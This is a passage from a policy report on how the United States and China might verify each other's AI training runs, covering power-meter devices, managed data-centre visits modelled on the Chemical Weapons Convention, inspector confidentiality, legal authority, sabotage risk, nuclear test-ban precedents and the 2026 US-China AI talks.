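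For protection against tampered equipment, Kowitt and colleagues point to an earlier proposal. The inspectors supply several identical copies, the host takes all but two apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. With *n* copies, the proposal puts the chance of undetected tampering at:

*2 ÷ (n × (n − 1))*

For ten copies this is about 2%. But the formula gives the chance that the two survivors are the two copies someone altered. A cheat who only wants to steal data may need just one altered copy, such as one with a hidden memory, and that copy has a 20% chance of surviving. Reducing this to 1% would take 200 copies, which might be affordable for a small box of electronics.

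A device for power readings should be easier to trust than one for warheads. If it leaked everything its meter supplied, it would reveal the raw power trace, which would be far less damaging to the host than revealing a bomb design. The site test also needs little computation. It works on 16-second pieces of the record, each containing 32 readings at 2 Hz, so the 1980s computers that some nuclear researchers have proposed for their transparency could probably run it. The host would still have to check the device for microphones, radios and anything else that could collect more than power readings.

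The observer can test whether the device reports accurately by using work for which the observer already knows the correct answer. A three-hour pause is an easy test, because it leaves only 21 hours in the agreed range, so an accurate device has to return "not consistent" for that day. A harder test would have the operator serve simulated customers at close to 130 MW for 13 hours, to see whether the device detects that the cadence was missing for most of the day. Kimpson recommends controls like the second, which closely resemble the declared work.

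The test's criteria may reveal a secret. If the agreement specified a cadence between 0.9 and 1.1 cycles a second, anyone who read it would know the cycle length. A wide range avoids this but makes imitation easier. The host could instead store a recording of its real training program inside the device as a reference, much as warhead researchers use a measurement of a genuine warhead, called a template. The observer then needs to know that the reference is authentic. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training completely. If a host could run pointless work during the reference recording, the device might later approve the same work.

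*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious approach that builds the checks into the AI hardware. A secret facility might then prove that it was analysing data and not training a powerful model, without revealing the data. The facility would also have to show that the data could not leave for processing elsewhere. The observer would learn much more than a power meter could show, but the approach would depend on trusting the kind of electronics that Kowitt and colleagues consider impossible to inspect fully.

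### Managed access to a data centre

Visitors remember what they see, so the host has to decide beforehand what to show them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for this, called managed access. They matter most in a challenge inspection, which one member state can request at a site in another if it suspects a violation.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. The host may also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present, which works like an information barrier. It may also require inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

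In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector view a room from the doorway. A host that gives less than full access must try to settle the concern in some other way, and it must not use secrecy to conceal a violation. No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute.

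Applied to the mid-run visit in April, they might work as follows:

- **Shrouded racks.** The operator covers the network cabinets and the cooling pipes, but leaves the servers' identifiers visible. It cannot simply throw a cloth over a working rack, which needs a constant flow of air, so it would use screens or solid panels. The visitors lose their view of how the chips connect, and with it some ability to spot a hidden link to another site. They could ask the operator to open a few panels chosen at random.
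- **Fixed routes.** The visitors follow a marked path with an escort. This would ruin the random check of servers if the path passed only the best halls, so the route should reach every hall that the host has declared, and the visitors should choose the racks by lot once they are inside.
- **No private devices.** Phones, watches and laptops stay outside. The visitors use a camera and a thermal imager that both sides have examined, and the host reviews the pictures before they leave. The observer gives up independent recordings, and the host might delete an awkward picture by calling it sensitive. A sealed copy on site would allow the two sides to argue about it later.
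- **Agreed questions.** The visitors may ask how many servers the operator has replaced since March, but not how many parameters the model has. Written questions let the host prepare careful answers. They also make it hard to follow up a strange one, so the agreement should allow some further questions about anything that contradicts the declaration.

The host could also object to particular inspectors. The treaty's general rules of verification require the inspectorate to send the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors to each member state, which can accept or reject them. A similar rule would let a host turn away an engineer who had recently worked for a competing developer. For challenge inspections, the treaty also bars anyone from the accusing or the accused state from serving on the team. Two AI rivals could likewise send inspectors from third countries, who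 would have less reason to pass on what they saw, but the rivals would then lose the chance to look for themselves.

An exercise in December 2010 showed that such precautions can easily defeat the purpose of a visit. Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and the organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work or whether someone could fool their radiation detector. Vague language also left the two sides with different ideas of what the building was for. The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into the dismantlement process.

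The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much, because a nervous host will restrict them heavily. It recommends agreeing on procedures and definitions well in advance, over several visits if necessary. For a data centre, the two sides would need to define "idle", "server" and "training run". The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 found that confidence is also easily disrupted during a visit.

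A purpose-built site would need fewer covers. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less unrelated work. This is practical for new sites but does little for a host whose largest cluster already shares a building with its customers' data.

### What inspectors may keep

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to protect the secrets of the companies its inspectors visit. The rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* come close to describing what a neutral custodian of AI data would have to do.

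The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may request only the minimum information it needs. A state can designate information about itself as confidential, and the OPCW then treats it as such and assigns it a confidentiality grade. OPCW (2008) guidance bases the grade on how much damage disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage it could give someone else. Under a similar test, the end date of a training run could get a lower grade once the model is on sale.

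Plans and photographs that OPCW inspectors need only for one facility may stay locked up there, and a data centre could keep its wiring diagram and list of chips in the same way. As far as possible, the OPCW stores other information in a form that does not directly identify the facility. Inspectors are not allowed to record things they notice by accident that are unrelated to the treaty, and their reports may contain only relevant facts. The OPCW can make a report even less sensitive before sending it to other states.

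Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A more general ban on disclosure has no end date. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If the state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly, and in serious cases the employee can lose immunity from prosecution.

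These rules do more to deter leaks than to compensate the companies harmed by them. The OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose, so a company that lost a trade secret could not claim compensation from it. Operators of AI data centres would probably raise this early, since a competitor could profit from a stolen network design long before any investigation ended. The host government could offer to cover such losses, though it would be hard to agree on what a leaked design was worth.

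## Whether rival states and private companies would agree

Limits on what observers may see and keep make an agreement less costly, but a government still needs a reason to sign one. The case that the United States and China have such a reason depends on four premises:

1. Each government fears a surprise from the other's AI more than it fears exposing its own.
2. Each learns about as much as it reveals.
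3. Each can bind the companies that own the data centres.
4. What the observer learns does not help it attack or rob the host.

A deal is still possible if the second and fourth are partly false, since a state may accept an unequal bargain or a small risk. If the first is false, at least one side has little to gain. If the third is false, a government cannot keep its promises.

### Fear of surprise and fear of exposure

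Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines two states that keep competing but value what he calls reciprocal warning, in which each learns of the other's large training runs early enough to respond. Without that warning, a state that suspects a hidden lead may start an emergency programme of its own, which could harm both sides more than the secrecy helped them.

Daley also explains why the state that is ahead might refuse. If a large enough lead in AI becomes permanent, warning the rival gives up that advantage, so only the state that is behind would welcome the exchange. The first premise therefore depends on how long each government expects a lead to last.

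The gap between American and Chinese AI looks small on at least one measure. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American chatbot led the best Chinese one by 39 points in a ranking based on users' preferences. With that lead, users would prefer the American chatbot's answer about 55% of the time. But the ranking is weak evidence about hacking or automated research, where the gap could be wider.

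Experts disagree about whether a close race helps cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates any talks, according to VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster. By Daley's reasoning, a close race should make warning more attractive, because neither side can count on a lasting monopoly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, by contrast, thinks President Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That confidence may be enough for talks about shared dangers, but it is a weaker reason to let a rival watch training runs.

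The surprises both governments have discussed so far are mostly accidents. Huxiu relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, during the American conflict with Iran, because of an AI-generated report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. A senior analyst noticed at the last moment that the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. A power meter at a data centre would not have prevented this. The first premise is plausible, but neither government has publicly acted as though it fears a secret training run more than it fears foreign observers.

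### Who would learn more

An American observer would start with less information, because public records cover American data centres better than Chinese ones. Chinese local governments do publish investment approvals and tenders, and in 2025 Bloomberg used such documents to find plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. But the reporters could not establish that the chips had arrived.

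The table compares what each side would gain from an identical exchange. The entries are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured this.

| Measure | What the United States would learn | What China would learn | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Real use of sites with few public records, and the dates of runs | The dates of runs at sites whose capacity is largely known | United States |
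| Overflights | Details of cooling plant and generators at less documented sites | Little beyond satellite pictures and permits | United States, though its satellites reduce the gain |
| Site visits | Which chips China uses, how many, and how well they work together | How operators cool and connect the newest American chips | United States on strategy, China on engineering |

Site visits would be the hardest measure to balance between the two sides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they can buy under licence because they are trying to build their own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thinks those companies are probably many years behind. Counting the chips at a large Chinese site would test that opinion, so Washington has good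 reason to want a visit and Beijing has good reason to refuse.

A count could also expose smuggling. If a Chinese cluster contained chips bought in breach of American export controls, a list of their identifiers would help American investigators find the sellers. The host might therefore declare a site with only Chinese chips and leave out a more powerful one. The United States could promise not to use the list for enforcement, but members of Congress who support the controls would probably object.

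Chinese organisations may train some of their AI models abroad. TechRadar reports new American restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. An exchange limited to each side's own territory would miss training runs on those chips, so the United States would learn less than the table suggests.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be cautious.

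Still, each side only has to gain more than it loses, and the two sides could trade different things. China might provide hourly readings from several sites in return for visits to an American site with older chips, where the cooling and network designs have lost much of their commercial value. The second premise is therefore false for most identical exchanges, but negotiators could partly correct the imbalance. However, equal numbers of visits would be easier to defend in public, because opponents on both sides could call an unequal trade a bad deal.

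### Legal authority over private sites

The American government can promise China a site visit, but it cannot simply order a company to allow one. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them.

Congress dealt with this problem for chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first notifies the plant and asks for consent, which the owner or operator may refuse for any reason or none. What happens next depends on the kind of inspection:

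- For a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative search warrant. It has to show that the treaty covers the plant and that the inspectorate selected it under the treaty's rules. It does not have to suspect the company of anything.
- For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to expect a violation.

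Obstructing a legally authorized inspection is an offence, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The act also lets companies seek compensation from the United States for harm that inspectors cause, so a company that loses trade secrets does not have to pursue an international body that is not liable.

A law for AI data centres could copy much of this. Timed visits would be routine, so an administrative warrant should be enough, and before the run began the government could apply for a single warrant covering all three visits. The law would have to define the covered sites, perhaps by power or number of chips, and specify whose consent is needed, because a developer may rent chips from a cloud company that rents the building from someone else. The penalty would have to be far higher than $25,000, which an AI developer could treat as a small fee for keeping foreigners out.

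Two American conditions on chemical weapons inspections would cause trouble if Congress repeated them for AI. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and China could reasonably demand the same power. The Senate also insisted that no sample taken in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A similar rule for data would prevent the sharing of power readings, which have to leave the country to be useful to a rival.

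Overflights raise fewer legal problems. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the government did not need a warrant to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from public airspace. It suggested that more sophisticated sensors might require one, so a company could still challenge infrared flights. The law on power readings is less settled. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search by collecting household electricity data every 15 minutes, although it found the search reasonable. A data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a home, but its readings would go to a foreign government twice a second.

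Legislation also takes time. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but international inspectors did not enter its commercial plants until May 2000, even though the main chemical trade association supported the convention. AI companies would at best be divided. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to training. But Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Amodei combines this with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. An executive with those views might admit American evaluators but refuse Chinese ones.

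Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that California could try out cooperation before the federal government does. California could require companies to keep records, but it could not agree with Beijing on its own to admit Chinese observers, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their other agreements with foreign powers.

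A government-owned computing centre would be a more practical place to start, because it has no private owner to persuade. The two states could test their meters and visit procedures there while legislators worked on the law. The observer would gain experience with the method, but would not observe the companies that build the most capable models.

China's government has more direct power over companies, but its current AI rules do not cover this case either. Zhao explains that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. A model kept for internal use could fall outside them, and no independent evaluator has a continuing right to watch training. China's counter-espionage law also covers data related to national security, so an operator would want a written exemption before sending readings to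 Washington. If it wanted to, Beijing could probably arrange this faster than Congress could.

### Targeting, sabotage and espionage

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that reassures an observer can also reveal weaknesses the observer could exploit in a later war. He suggests that a monitor at a data centre might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support military work.

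A rival with satellites already knows where the site is, but closer observation could help it choose what to attack there. A photograph taken at an angle or a walk through the site could show that the whole cluster depends on two transformers or one pumping station. Large transformers can take years to replace, so damage to a few of them could stop the site for longer than damage to the roof. American officials had a similar worry about Russia's Open Skies images. The host can reduce this risk by keeping visitors away from the electrical yard, but then the visitors cannot check for cables that bypass the meter.

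Live power readings would show a saboteur within seconds whether an attack had worked. Sharing the readings a few weeks late would remove most of that benefit. The meter could also give hackers a way into the site's network. The operator could prevent this by keeping the meter off that network and sending its readings over a link that physically cannot carry anything back.

Advance notice could also invite sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give the rival dominance, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such projects. A host that announced a record-breaking three-month training run would give a nervous rival that long to stop it. But a rival with no information might attack because it overestimated the run's size. Observation could prevent that mistake, but it would not reassure a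 rival that considered the run's true size intolerable.

The political climate makes espionage the easiest objection to raise. Huxiu reports that on 8 September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, shortly before the two presidents met, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The talks continued after both episodes, but an American president would have struggled to announce that month that Chinese engineers would inspect Nvidia's newest hardware.

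Daley adds that years of stored readings, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might reveal a developer's schedule or the reliability of a country's computing. He proposes a standard called filterability, under which the host can check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it a matter of conjecture whether anyone can meet this standard against a hostile state.

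India and Pakistan offer a modest precedent for telling an enemy where valuable sites are. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every January since 1992. Either could leave a secret site off its list, and the promise might not survive a major war. But the exchange has continued through several armed crises. The United States and China could similarly promise not to attack each other's declared data centres, including by cyberattack.

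The fourth premise holds fairly well for delayed power readings and for overflights of buildings that satellites already photograph. It is weakest for site visits, even with managed access.

### Three inspections or seven

Even if both governments accepted these measures in principle, they would still have to agree on how much access was enough. Disagreement over a similar question helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union saw the visits as an opportunity for spying.

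The two sides argued over the annual number of inspections for years:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3, later none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | None, later 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

A misunderstanding made the last step harder. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, and he thought he had met the American terms. President Kennedy replied that the only figure the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten.

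Daley writes that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose, for example, that 100 suspicious tremors occurred a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but a calculation like this cannot determine how high the chance of detection needs to be.

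Technical doubts also served political purposes. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easiest, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to do undetected. The negotiating states had also not agreed on inspection procedures or treaty language. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

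Daley expects the same contest over AI. Fear of espionage leads a host to restrict access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. He recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

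Cooperative measures avoid part of this problem because they set no limit that anyone has to verify. Three site visits may be acceptable, even if a treaty's opponents would insist on seven. Critics can still make the opposite complaint, that a government is letting a rival's experts inside in return for evidence that proves very little.

### The US-China talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), quoting the Chinese commerce ministry. Huxiu reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the American trade representative in New York on 20 September for eight hours of trade talks. Trade and finance officials therefore lead the dialogue, but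 overflights and site visits would also involve the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than China's "in November". Neither passage mentions power readings, overflights, site visits or any other way to observe training.

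Even the incident channel lacked basic rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and China insists on equal terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Shared power readings would also need domestic reporting systems.

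The two sides described their plans for November differently. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian listed three aims: a common classification of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. None of these plans would let either government look at the other's data centres.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news group, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as upcoming and proposed that it cover what developers must do before releasing a system. No account of a meeting on the 27th seems to have followed. In early December, the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From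 Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

The presidents did discuss AI there on 19 November. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump said afterwards that both men wanted to regulate it for safety. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

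Some Chinese experts want the incident channel to work but oppose slowing AI down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, urged the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue but accused Washington of promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. A request to inspect Chinese chips would strengthen that suspicion unless the United States offered a concession on export controls. The US trade representative had kept those controls off the agenda in September.

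American experts are also cautious. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Shared power readings would require less than a treaty but would still go well beyond anything the two governments have announced.

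The dialogue also depends on wider US-China relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 and that the two presidents are next expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
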